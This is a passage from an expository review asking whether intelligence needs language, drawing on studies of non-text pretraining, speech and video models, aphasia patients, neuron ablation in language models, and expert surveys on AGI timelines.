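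Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained networks with GPT-2's design to predict these patterns, each on a different rule. They then froze most of the weights and tested the networks on two kinds of puzzle inspired by François Chollet's ARC, and on predicting moves in chess games between strong players. In the harder puzzles, the network had to predict the next picture when several shapes changed colour, turned and moved at once.

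Networks trained on rules that produce intricate patterns generally learned the puzzles faster than those trained on rules that produce blank or repeating ones. Some chaotic rules also gave poor results on the harder tasks, probably because the patterns were too close to random to learn from. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity".

That goes far beyond the evidence. Nearly all the networks solved the puzzles in the end, so the researchers measured how quickly each one learned, a sensible measure on Chollet's view of intelligence. But they mainly compared networks trained on different automata with each other and with an untrained network, so the results don't show whether text would have been better preparation. They also used only one learning rate for each kind of puzzle, and Rothermel and colleagues had shown how much that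 choice can matter with frozen networks.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used richer automata and did compare them with text. Each automaton is a 12 × 12 grid of cells, and its rule is a small neural network with random weights. Every sequence has a new rule, so the model can't memorise the rules and has to infer each one from the earlier steps, which resembles GPT-3's few-shot learning.

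After 164 million tokens of this, the models trained on text, code or mathematics in the usual way. In the main experiments, the first stage lowered perplexity by up to about 6%, and the models reached the same error up to 1.6 times as fast. A 6% fall in perplexity is only about 0.09 bits per token, but the improvement persisted after a model with three billion weights had trained on 98 billion tokens of text.

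The automata also worked better as a first stage than ordinary text did, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. This doesn't show that automata are better training data in general, because both sets of models later trained on billions of tokens of text, so a little more at the start taught them hardly anything new. Lee and colleagues think that a model trained on text first learns shallow local patterns, such as which words often go together, while one trained on automata has to infer a hidden rule from the beginning.

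The gains on reasoning were uneven. On school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of tasks, the score with four tries rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, compared with 29.7% for models that had started on text. Scores on a programming test did not improve significantly.

Two other studies from 2026 used data generated by simple computer procedures instead of automata. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that when such data made up the first 0.1% to 0.3% of training, models reached the same error with 55% of the usual text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

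*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tests reasoning more directly. Small models first spent as little as 1% of their training on a task about a stack, which works like a pile of plates: the last one added is the first to come off. The models later did better at questions that take several steps, such as who was mayor of the city where a certain painter was born. On one such test, they scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, although they predicted text no better than other models. A task about a queue, where the first item added is the first to leave, didn't produce the same gains. Mixing the stack task in with the text worked much less well, and adding it afterwards didn't help.

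Lee and colleagues explain these results by arguing that text is good training material mainly because of its structure, and less because of its meaning. They hope eventually to train models almost entirely on artificial data and then teach them meaning from a small, carefully chosen collection of text. If that worked, language would still be useful, but much less of a model's general ability would come from it.

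The experiments support part of this. Some of the skills that help a network with language and multi-step questions can come from data without any words. But the studies that tested language all added text afterwards, usually in far larger amounts. Lee and colleagues also found that, for most of the automata they tried, the benefit stopped growing after a certain amount of data. And the automata's patterns of coloured cells don't contain the number words or other ready-made concepts that Lupyan and colleagues emphasise. A network might learn from automata how to look for a rule but still need language to learn which concepts people have found useful.

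### Speech in place of text

Speech-only language models are trained on sound, without any written text. Like the models trained on recordings from babies' homes, they learn to predict the next label in a sequence that an encoder makes from sound. In a typical system, the encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers, and a program sorts these lists into, say, 500 groups, which serve as the labels. To make the system talk, another network turns the labels back into sound.

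In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 such models, with 20 million to 823 million weights. They tested grammar with a spoken version of BLiMP and also used two tests with short spoken stories. In the easier story test, the model has to prefer the real ending to one from another story. In the harder one, the wrong ending is about the same people and events, so the model needs some common sense. Guessing scores 50% on all three tests.

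Cuervo and Marxer's best speech model scored 61.3% on grammar, 78.0% on the easier story test and 56.7% on the harder one. A text model about eight times as large scored 80.0%, 97.5% and 76.2%. Size doesn't explain the gap, because another speech-only model, with seven billion weights, did worse than theirs on all three tests.

They then estimated how fast each kind of model improves. Until scores start to level off, performance Q grows with the amount of computation C roughly as

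Q ∝ C^γ

where a larger γ means faster improvement. For grammar, γ was 0.066 with text and 0.021 with speech. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16. For the same improvement, a speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021) times as much, or about 1,400 times. The other tests give smaller but still large differences:

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Extra computation a speech model needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
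|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Story ending, easier | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Story ending, harder | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

One reason is that speech takes more units to represent than text does. In Cuervo and Marxer's largest collection of recordings, an hour of speech became about 70,000 labels. At 150 words a minute, that is roughly eight labels per word, whereas a text model usually needs one or two tokens. Their models could take in only about a dozen sentences at once, too few to follow the plot of an audiobook. The models learned more about how stories end from short artificial stories read aloud by a computer than from the same amount of audiobook recordings.

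For a while, making the models larger didn't look like a solution. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation, but calls further growth impractical with current computers and recordings unless researchers add text or find a better way to represent or model speech.

Adding text does help. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compared models that continue a piece of speech. The speech-only models did far worse than text models on a perplexity measure of their output, but a model that also wrote text as it spoke closed much of the gap. The sequences of sounds were about equally realistic with and without the text. The speech-only models had therefore learned how English sounds, but much less about how to say something sensible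 in it.

In November 2026, researchers at Meta and elsewhere reported a large improvement without text. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) argue in *GSLM2* that one sequence of labels can't both keep the small differences between sounds and bring out the larger patterns that make sentences predictable. Different layers of an encoder are good at different parts of this, so their system takes labels from several layers and predicts all the sequences together. The encoder also learns its labels during training, whereas older systems sort the sounds into groups afterwards.

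Earlier speech models could need up to 10,000 times as much data as text models for similar results. Higuchi and colleagues report reducing the gap by about two orders of magnitude, which would bring a gap of 10,000 times down to about 100. They tested whether the system could tell real words from invented ones, its grammar, and its performance on the easier story test. On these tests, it also did better than competing models that had learned from both speech and text. However, the reported reduction leaves out the harder story test, which is the closest to reasoning. The largest training set is also still six million hours of speech, about 375 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake.

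The speech results show how much a text model gains because people have already turned sound into writing. They are also a reason not to rely too heavily on how quickly a system learns from a particular kind of data. The same language looked thousands of times harder to learn as speech than as text, and a better choice of labels removed much of the difference. The results don't test whether a general mind needs language, because speech is language too.

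### Video in place of text

Video is a more serious alternative to text, because it shows events without describing them. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 3, can do many visual tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It can pick out the objects in a picture, find their edges, simulate the use of tools, and solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles. Wiedemer and colleagues compare this with the way language models became able to do many different tasks after learning only to predict text. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) mentions related work in which video models outlined parts of the body in medical scans.

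But Veo 3 also learned from language. People use it by describing the video they want, and a model can learn to follow descriptions only from captioned footage. Someone who wants it to solve a maze can ask for a video of an object moving along the path to the exit. The captions may have taught it to treat "maze" and "exit" as general concepts, much as Lupyan and colleagues would expect. Its success therefore supports large-scale prediction as a method but can't show that a machine could do the same without language.

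Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, compared the two routes more directly. They added a small number of new weights to a pretrained language model and a pretrained video model, then trained those weights on puzzles, which the language model received as text and the video model as pictures. The tasks included ARC, visual games, route planning and predicting cellular automata. The video model needed fewer examples than the language model to do well.

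Words are unlikely to explain the video model's advantage. Most video generators of this type also learn from captioned footage, so words could have helped here too, but the language model had also learned from words, and nothing suggests it had learned less about them.

The form of the puzzles probably explains some of the video model's advantage. In a picture of a grid ten cells wide, a cell touches the one below it, but in text the same two cells are about ten tokens apart, and the language model has to infer that they are neighbours. This makes puzzles about shapes easier for the video model before any reasoning begins. The results on route-finding tasks also don't conflict with Lupyan and colleagues' view, because many animals are good at finding routes, and Lupyan and colleagues expect nonlinguistic training to do well at animal intelligence.

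ARC is harder for them to explain, because its puzzles require the solver to notice an abstract relation and apply it to a new case. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025) tests a video model, CogVideoX1.5, on these puzzles by turning each example into a short video that shows the first grid and switches to the answer halfway through. After training on a puzzle's few examples, the model receives a new grid and generates the rest of the video. It solved some puzzles although its original training contained nothing like them, but it was still far behind the best systems. That original training also included text, since the model normally makes videos from written descriptions.

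### Abstract puzzles without any words

A fair test of the prediction about abstract thought needs a network that has never been exposed to language and a task that requires abstraction. This excludes the networks trained on brackets or automata and then on text, as well as the speech models and the video generators. Zhang and colleagues' networks qualify because they learned only from automata before the puzzles, but those puzzles used a short list of changes that the networks could practise at length.

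The best evidence against the prediction comes from image networks that solve ARC puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes one called VARC, which treats each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. VARC learns from ARC's 400 training puzzles and hundreds of thousands of program-generated examples. Before it answers a test puzzle, it also trains briefly on that puzzle's examples. With a fairly small network and no words, it solved a large share of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test.

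So a network can solve many puzzles about abstract relations without language. It's less clear how much reasoning this takes. VARC was trained on a large number of grids from the same family of puzzles, and *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* notes that its success doesn't establish what kind of reasoning each puzzle needs. People also designed the puzzles and wrote the program that generates the extra examples, so they had already chosen which abstractions were worth learning. In Lupyan and colleagues' account, a vocabulary singles out abstractions for a child in much the same way.

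A related system, Nat-ARC, relies less on this kind of practice. It starts with a network trained on ordinary photographs without labels, then trains on ARC puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* reports that this improves on the abstract reasoning of a VARC-like model. If so, a network can learn something useful for abstract puzzles from images alone. That would count against the strong claim that abstraction depends on language, but less against the claim that a system needs language to become good at abstraction across many subjects, because these networks only solve grid puzzles.

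Lupyan and colleagues also predicted difficulty in working out what other people believe. None of these experiments tests that, because a grid of coloured cells includes no people who could hold a mistaken belief.

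## Brains and models with language damaged or missing

Researchers can't ethically raise a child without language to see how well it thinks, but they can study adults who lost most of their language after a stroke and deaf children who grew up without any language they could perceive. If thinking depends on language, both groups should reason badly. Researchers can also deliberately damage a language model, for example by switching off the parts it uses for grammar, and check whether it can still add.

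### Adults who lost language but can still reason

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko is one of the best-known defenders of the view that people don't think in language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, rely mainly on evidence from brain scans and from people with brain damage. One can hold their view without having a low opinion of language models. Piantadosi, for example, is one of two researchers who argued, against Bender and Koller, that a model can learn much of what words mean from text.

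A scanner can show which parts of the brain are most active by tracking changes in the blood supply. To find someone's language areas, researchers compare activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences, most of them in the left half of the brain, make up the language network. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and to both grammar and word meanings. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network is nearly inactive when the same person does arithmetic or logic, reads computer code or works out what other people believe. These tasks rely on other networks, including one that handles many kinds of difficult problem and another that becomes active when people think about someone else's thoughts.

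Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, looked more closely at whether logic uses the brain's language areas, which earlier studies had left unclear. They scanned 29 adults doing puzzles, with at least 17 doing each kind. In one puzzle, people had to work out the rule that turns [1 2 3] into [3 2 1] and [8 6] into [6 8], then apply it to [5 9 2]. The language areas were slightly more active while people looked for a rule than while they applied one they already knew, but reading sentences had an effect more than four times as large.

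In another puzzle, people judged whether a conclusion follows from two statements. From "If the block is large, then it is not yellow" and "The block is large", it is easy to conclude that the block is not yellow. If the second statement is instead "The block is yellow", it is harder to conclude that the block is not large. Both problems activated the language areas, since people had to read them, but the harder one didn't activate those areas more. That suggests people use the language network to read the problem and some other part of the brain to solve it.

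Scans can miss brief activity, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge, so their two patients are the stronger evidence. S.A. and G.S. had lost most of their language in their forties. They scored near chance on grammar tests and had great difficulty telling who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet in a test on paper, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules for number lists and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people of similar age. When asked to choose the missing piece of a visual pattern, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which puts them in roughly the top 1% and the top 4% for their ages, respectively.

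A single clear case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without working language, though two patients are too few to show how aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, usually affects reasoning. Kean and colleagues chose people with very severe aphasia because someone with a milder form might be reasoning with whatever language was left. The men didn't try the problems about blocks, which are in words, so the evidence about purely deductive reasoning comes only from the scans.

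People can also have good language but impaired reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues point to Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder in which people have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, and to people who reason poorly after a brain injury but still speak well. Good grammar therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning in people, and the BabyLM models had good grammar without much knowledge of the world.

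Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages look like good tools for communication. For example, common words tend to be short, and related words tend to stand close together, which makes sentences easier to say and understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky has taken the ambiguity of language as a sign that it is mainly for thinking, because ambiguity ought to hinder communication. They reply that listeners can usually tell the right meaning from context, so a language can reuse its short, easy words.

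This is good evidence that the needs of communication shaped language, but people can use a tool for more than one thing. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies that language isn't for anything, and that it creates thoughts rather than just expressing them. He bases this on aesthetics and linguistic theory. Anyone who takes his view still has to explain how S.A. and G.S. came up with their rules.

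### Adults who lost language and reason badly

Other researchers have found that people with aphasia do reason worse on average. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 people whose strokes had left their language within the normal range. All had damage to the left side of the brain. The tests needed little or no language:

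| Test | Average score with aphasia (%) | Average score without aphasia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 34.8 | 60.8 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49.0 | 68.5 |
| Matching photographs of faces | 81 | 84 |

After Baldo and colleagues adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage, only the difference in ordering pictures was statistically significant. That test requires the most reasoning, so they concluded that language helps people reason.

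They found a similar pattern in a larger group of 81 patients who had to sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape. Whenever a patient had followed the rule for a while, the examiner changed it without warning. Patients with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the six rules, compared with 4.4 for patients without aphasia. The patients who understood speech least well also tended to sort worst. After similar adjustments, the correlation was 0.46, so comprehension accounted for about a fifth of the differences in sorting (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

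Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas with other functions, and a stroke often damages both. This is a serious problem for the comparison. In the group that took the picture tests, people with aphasia had lost about 136 cubic centimetres of brain tissue on average, compared with 32 for the others. A statistical adjustment can account for the amount of damage, but not for which neighbouring areas it reached.

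The individual results are also less striking than the averages. By the test's standards for their age, only five of the 37 people with aphasia were clearly impaired at putting pictures in order, and seven at finding what was missing, which is supposed to need less reasoning. Most therefore had no severe problem with either task, and it isn't clear that reasoning suffered more than anything else.

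Baldo and colleagues suspect that what is missing is inner speech, the silent talking many people notice when they work through a problem. Healthy people solve some problems less well while repeating nonsense syllables, but tapping a rhythm disturbs them much less. Jill Bolte Taylor, a brain scientist who had a stroke, wrote of a "dramatic silence" inside her head and said she no longer thought in the same way.

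Kean and colleagues object that many of these experiments didn't check whether the spoken task and the other task were equally difficult. Repeating syllables also occupies the areas that control speech sounds, which are separate from the language network. They accept that words can help people keep track of intermediate results, but so can digits and diagrams. People multiply 47 by 36 better on paper than in their heads, but that doesn't show that multiplication is a kind of writing.

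Researchers disagree in a similar way about machines. Lupyan and colleagues note that language models often do better at a task when they first write out their reasoning, and compare this to inner speech. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reviews evidence that the words themselves may not cause the improvement. On some tasks, models benefit from writing meaningless filler instead of reasoning, and researchers have also built models that take extra steps without producing any words. So the benefit may come partly from having more time to compute, though filler is unlikely to replace a long written proof, in which each line records a result that the next one needs.

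### Growing up without language

S.A. and G.S. had used language for more than four decades before they lost it, so their cases can't show whether people need language to learn to reason. To answer that question, researchers have to study people who missed out on language as children.

One of them is a woman Baldo and colleagues call Chelsea. She was born deaf in a rural area, and nobody treated her hearing loss or taught her to sign until she was 32. Her family communicated with her by pointing and miming. She grew up in a supportive home, where she did chores and looked after younger siblings. Doctors found almost nothing else wrong with her. After she got hearing aids and lessons, she learned many words but very little grammar. One of her sentences was "Two boy stand the play yard play."

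Between the ages of 32 and 41, she was average or better at finding what was missing from a picture, but always did badly at putting pictures in order. On a test with visual patterns, she solved every problem that only required continuing a pattern, but 20% of those that required working out how shapes were related. S.A. and G.S. did extremely well on a similar test. This difference is consistent with the idea that people need language to develop this kind of reasoning but can do without it afterwards.

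Chelsea had also missed school, and people get better at such puzzles with practice. Baldo and colleagues answer that a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores, and that her parents scored normally despite leaving school after the sixth and ninth grades. These points weaken the objection, but even six years of school give a child a lot of practice with puzzles and picture stories. It's also hard to rule out other causes with only one person.

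Studies of deaf children involve more people. Lupyan and colleagues cite research showing that children born deaf who don't learn a conventional sign language have trouble with some spatial problems and with working out what other people believe. But adults with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty with other people's beliefs. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that these adults can still use what they learned about beliefs before they lost language.

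Number words may work in the same way. Lupyan and colleagues say that people without them struggle with exact quantities, citing a 2011 study by Elizabet Spaepen and others of deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a conventional language. But someone who has learned to count may not need words to calculate. Fedorenko and colleagues note that a symbol such as "9" can represent a quantity as compactly as the word "nine", and that the language network doesn't respond when people do mathematics.

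So a person may need language to develop a skill but not to use it afterwards, much as a driver needs an instructor only while learning. On this view, someone can accept everything Kean and colleagues found and still believe that language is essential to human intelligence.

Fedorenko and colleagues have two answers. One is that in young children, the language network is already separate from the networks for reasoning. But the evidence comes from children of about four, who have been learning language for years. Scanning toddlers is difficult, and Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question what these areas do before a child has language.

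Fedorenko and colleagues' other answer is stronger. Many people who went without language for years have still learned mathematics, reasoned about relations between things, worked out chains of causes and come to know a great deal about the world. Crows, octopuses and babies who can't yet talk also solve some difficult problems. These cases show that complex thought is possible without language, although the researchers agree that some kinds of reasoning develop late in children who lack it.

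They attribute much of the harm to lost information, since people learn a lot about the world by being told. In this, they concede much of what Lupyan and colleagues claim. The remaining disagreement is whether language supplies only facts or also new ways of thinking. In some experiments, young children find it easier to match objects by relative size if someone calls the bigger one "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". The labels give no new information about the objects, but they draw the children's attention to a relation. This is a small example of what Lupyan and colleagues mean by an abstraction stored in a word. The experiments show that words can help a child notice a relation sooner, but not that the child would never have noticed it without them.

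### Switching off part of a model

In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, applied the findings about the brain to language models and distinguished formal from functional competence. A model needs formal competence to write "the keys are" instead of "the keys is", and functional competence to work out that keys will sink if someone drops them in a lake. If the two are separate in models, as they seem to be in people, damaging one should leave the other mostly intact.

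To test this, researchers use ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see which abilities suffer. First they have to find the right part. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that includes Fedorenko, searched for the neurons that matter most to each of 46 tasks. For agreement between subjects and verbs, the search works like this:

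1. The researchers write pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct continuations, such as "The key", which should continue with "is", and "The keys", which should continue with "are".
2. The model processes both, and a program records how active each neuron is each time.
3. The program calculates how much a small change in each neuron's activity would change the model's preference for the correct continuation.
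4. It combines these numbers into a score for every neuron:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect of a small change in activity

If a neuron's activity is 2.0 after "The key" and 0.5 after "The keys", and each unit of activity strengthens the preference for "is" by 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if its activity is the same both times, or if its activity has no effect on the answer, however much it changes.

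The formula estimates each neuron's effect without changing its activity and running the model again, which could take millions of runs for each pair in a large model. It assumes that a neuron's effect grows linearly with its activity. This is only roughly true, so the researchers tested the results by ablation. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, gave them the activity they would have on the other version of the problem, and measured how well the model did at a different task. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity had similar effects.

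The 46 tasks fell into four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical things, and reasoning about people. Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights. The table gives the average fall in accuracy after they disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on others:

| Neurons disabled | Fall on other tasks in the same group (%) | Fall on tasks in other groups (%) |
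|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling the language neurons caused mistakes in grammar and word forms but barely affected the models' reasoning. When neurons for physical reasoning were disabled, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed English. Spare capacity, which sometimes lets one part of a language model make up for the loss of another, can't easily explain these results, because disabling the same share of neurons did far more damage within a group than outside it.

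The groups weren't completely separate. The most important neurons for two tasks in the same group overlapped by an average of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different groups. Even 3.0% is much more than chance, because two random selections of one neuron in a thousand would hardly overlap. Some neurons therefore seem to help with several kinds of task, although Han and colleagues found that most of the important ones don't.

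The experiment also didn't require any model to reason with as little language comprehension as S.A. and G.S., who could barely understand sentences. Most of the questions about objects and people were in English, so the models with disabled language neurons must still have understood English to go on answering them. This is probably because of how the researchers chose the neurons. A model has to read both versions of a problem, so neurons used for reading in general should be about equally active each time and get low scores. The search is better at finding neurons that help to decide between "is" and "are".

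### Do the same circuits appear elsewhere?

Tasks in the same group often share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect the subject of a question instead of the kind of thinking it needs. Han and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In one check, the much weaker GPT-2 separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other, although it could represent the relevant words. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested the idea more directly in five smaller models, with about 2 billion to 8 billion weights each.

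The researchers looked for circuits, sets of connections between parts of a model that together do a task. The model used similar circuits to solve an arithmetic problem written in digits and the same problem written in words, as in "two times one plus three". But when they asked it to write "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating the answer, it used a different circuit. So the circuits depended more on what the model had to do than on the words or symbols it received.

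Kisako and colleagues also checked whether a circuit for one task could do another. They gave the model a problem and kept only one circuit working normally, while every other connection carried the signals for an altered version of the problem. The result is a score for how much of the normal behaviour the circuit reproduces:

F = (result with only the circuit working − result on the altered problem) / (normal result − result on the altered problem)

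Suppose a model normally scores the right answer to a sum 4 points above the wrong one, but scores it 2 points below when the problem is altered, a result of −2. If keeping the grammar circuit intact raises the result only to −1.4, then F = 0.6/6 = 0.1, so the grammar circuit reproduces a tenth of the model's normal behaviour on the sum. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate. This held even when both tasks required the model to work out a similar structure, such as which words in a sentence belong together and which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first.

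Other studies have found more overlap. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which people need to understand hints, such as when a guest says "It's cold in here" because they want someone to close the window. Across 48 models, those that did better at theory of mind also tended to do better at pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. After the researchers accounted for a model's size and type of training, its theory of mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language scores did.

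They then looked for units inside the models that respond more to stories about beliefs or intentions than to similar stories that don't require thinking about anyone's mind. Tests of what these units do gave what Tsvilodub and colleagues call "suggestive evidence" that models use some of the same machinery for both skills. The human brain appears to do so too.

This doesn't contradict the results on grammar and arithmetic, because pragmatics is a functional skill. But it shows that "language" isn't a single ability that a model either has or lacks. Understanding a hint may require much more knowledge of people than choosing the right form of a verb does. Mikolov and colleagues hoped to teach their machine through conversation, which wouldn't work well if it had learned only formal competence.

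*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to give 11 models something like aphasia. The researchers trained a program on recordings of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. The program learned to recognise Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense), and the kind of garbled output that only a broken model produces. The researchers then switched off some of a model's attention heads until its story resembled a patient's speech.

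In the main comparison, which used seven of the models, this worked in 38 of 42 cases. But the sets of heads that produced different kinds of aphasia overlapped a great deal, so damage to grammar and damage to meaning were hard to separate. This is evidence that functions within language are entangled, but it doesn't show whether language and reasoning share circuits, the question Han and colleagues asked. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also mentions researchers who compared damaged models with patients and concluded that their errors aren't really alike. So even if a damaged model's story resembles a patient's, that isn't strong evidence that the model works like a brain.

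### Where the separate parts came from

These experiments show that arithmetic and grammar are distinct abilities in a trained language model, but they don't show that arithmetic arose without language. The models that Han and colleagues tested had learned mainly by predicting text, and that process shaped both their neurons for arithmetic and their neurons for grammar. Reasoning in a language model may still depend on its having learned language, even if the two abilities use separate parts of the finished model.

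Han and colleagues suggest that learning from text could itself have produced the separation. To predict the end of a detective story, a model may need to follow the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet at once. If the same neurons did all of this, a correction that improved the model's grammar could make it worse at physics, as happens in catastrophic forgetting. Training on such varied text should therefore favour separate groups of neurons.

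A child learns division by listening to a teacher, and as an adult can do it with little help from the language network. A scan of the adult shows where division happens in the brain, but not how the adult learned it. Lupyan and colleagues raise a similar objection about models. They accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms to make verbs agree and to diagnose an illness, but think it would be wrong to conclude that its ability to diagnose is independent of language.

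The separation doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because a network trained on video and simulated physics might also develop separate parts for different kinds of problem without learning a word. Both sides could have predicted what Han and colleagues found, so the result is weak evidence about whether machines need language to learn to reason.

Ablation during training would be more informative. Researchers could test copies of a model saved at different stages of training to see whether it learns grammar before arithmetic. They could then switch off the grammar neurons in an early copy, keep them off while training continues, and see whether the model still learns to add. They would also need to switch off the same number of other neurons in a comparison copy, since any damage might slow learning. If only the loss of grammar neurons held back arithmetic, that would suggest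 that learning grammar helps a model learn arithmetic. If arithmetic developed normally, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model would still be learning from text and might start using other neurons for grammar.

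## What researchers expect, and how earlier expectations fared

In most surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will match people. These estimates provide little evidence about the role of language, because a researcher may expect general intelligence soon from a method that nobody has invented yet. In a few surveys, researchers instead judge whether current methods, which include language models, will be enough.

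### Whether current methods will be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, ran the best-known survey of this kind for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Scaling up means building larger networks and training them on more data with more computing power.

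The question asked only about scaling up current approaches, and it covered all of them, though The Decoder's headline presented the result as scepticism about language models. Someone could answer "unlikely" because they think language models are a dead end, or because they think the models just need a better memory. The survey doesn't show how many people hold each view. The 76% is therefore evidence against the forecast that scaling up current approaches will produce general intelligence, but hardly any evidence against the idea that language models bring it closer.

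The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a body, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose general intelligence, who may number far fewer than 475.

Of those who answered about reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. It's now hard to say whether they were right, because although the best models are neural networks, many also write and run programs, which are sets of explicit rules.

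A smaller, more recent survey by the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. For general intelligence, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. Even if the 103 were a random sample of researchers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the survey is weak evidence that most researchers think a breakthrough is necessary. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought one was necessary for superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts.

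The same people were fairly optimistic about dates. Of the 103, 23 said that general intelligence already existed, 25 expected it within two years, and another 20 expected it in three to five. These 68 people must include at least 19 of the 54 who said it takes a breakthrough. Those 19 presumably think the breakthrough will come soon or has already happened.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thinks something is missing. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in January that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He was using a demanding definition of general intelligence, which requires a system to have all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists.

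AI systems may help find whatever is missing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that people should take seriously the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research within a few years. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to AAAI's chapter on general intelligence, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude. If a language model helped invent a different kind of system that became generally intelligent, the language model would have been a step toward general intelligence, even though scaling it up had not been enough.

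### When they expect it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Under its strict definition of AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

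Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters gave a median year of 2047.

News reports can easily drop the assumption. For someone who gave all the experts' median answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

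0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and it would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. These are still estimates of what other panelists will say, which is a confusing thing to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report on the panel after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, gets earlier dates. According to the Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the group published its latest results in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. It asked respondents for the year by which they saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042.

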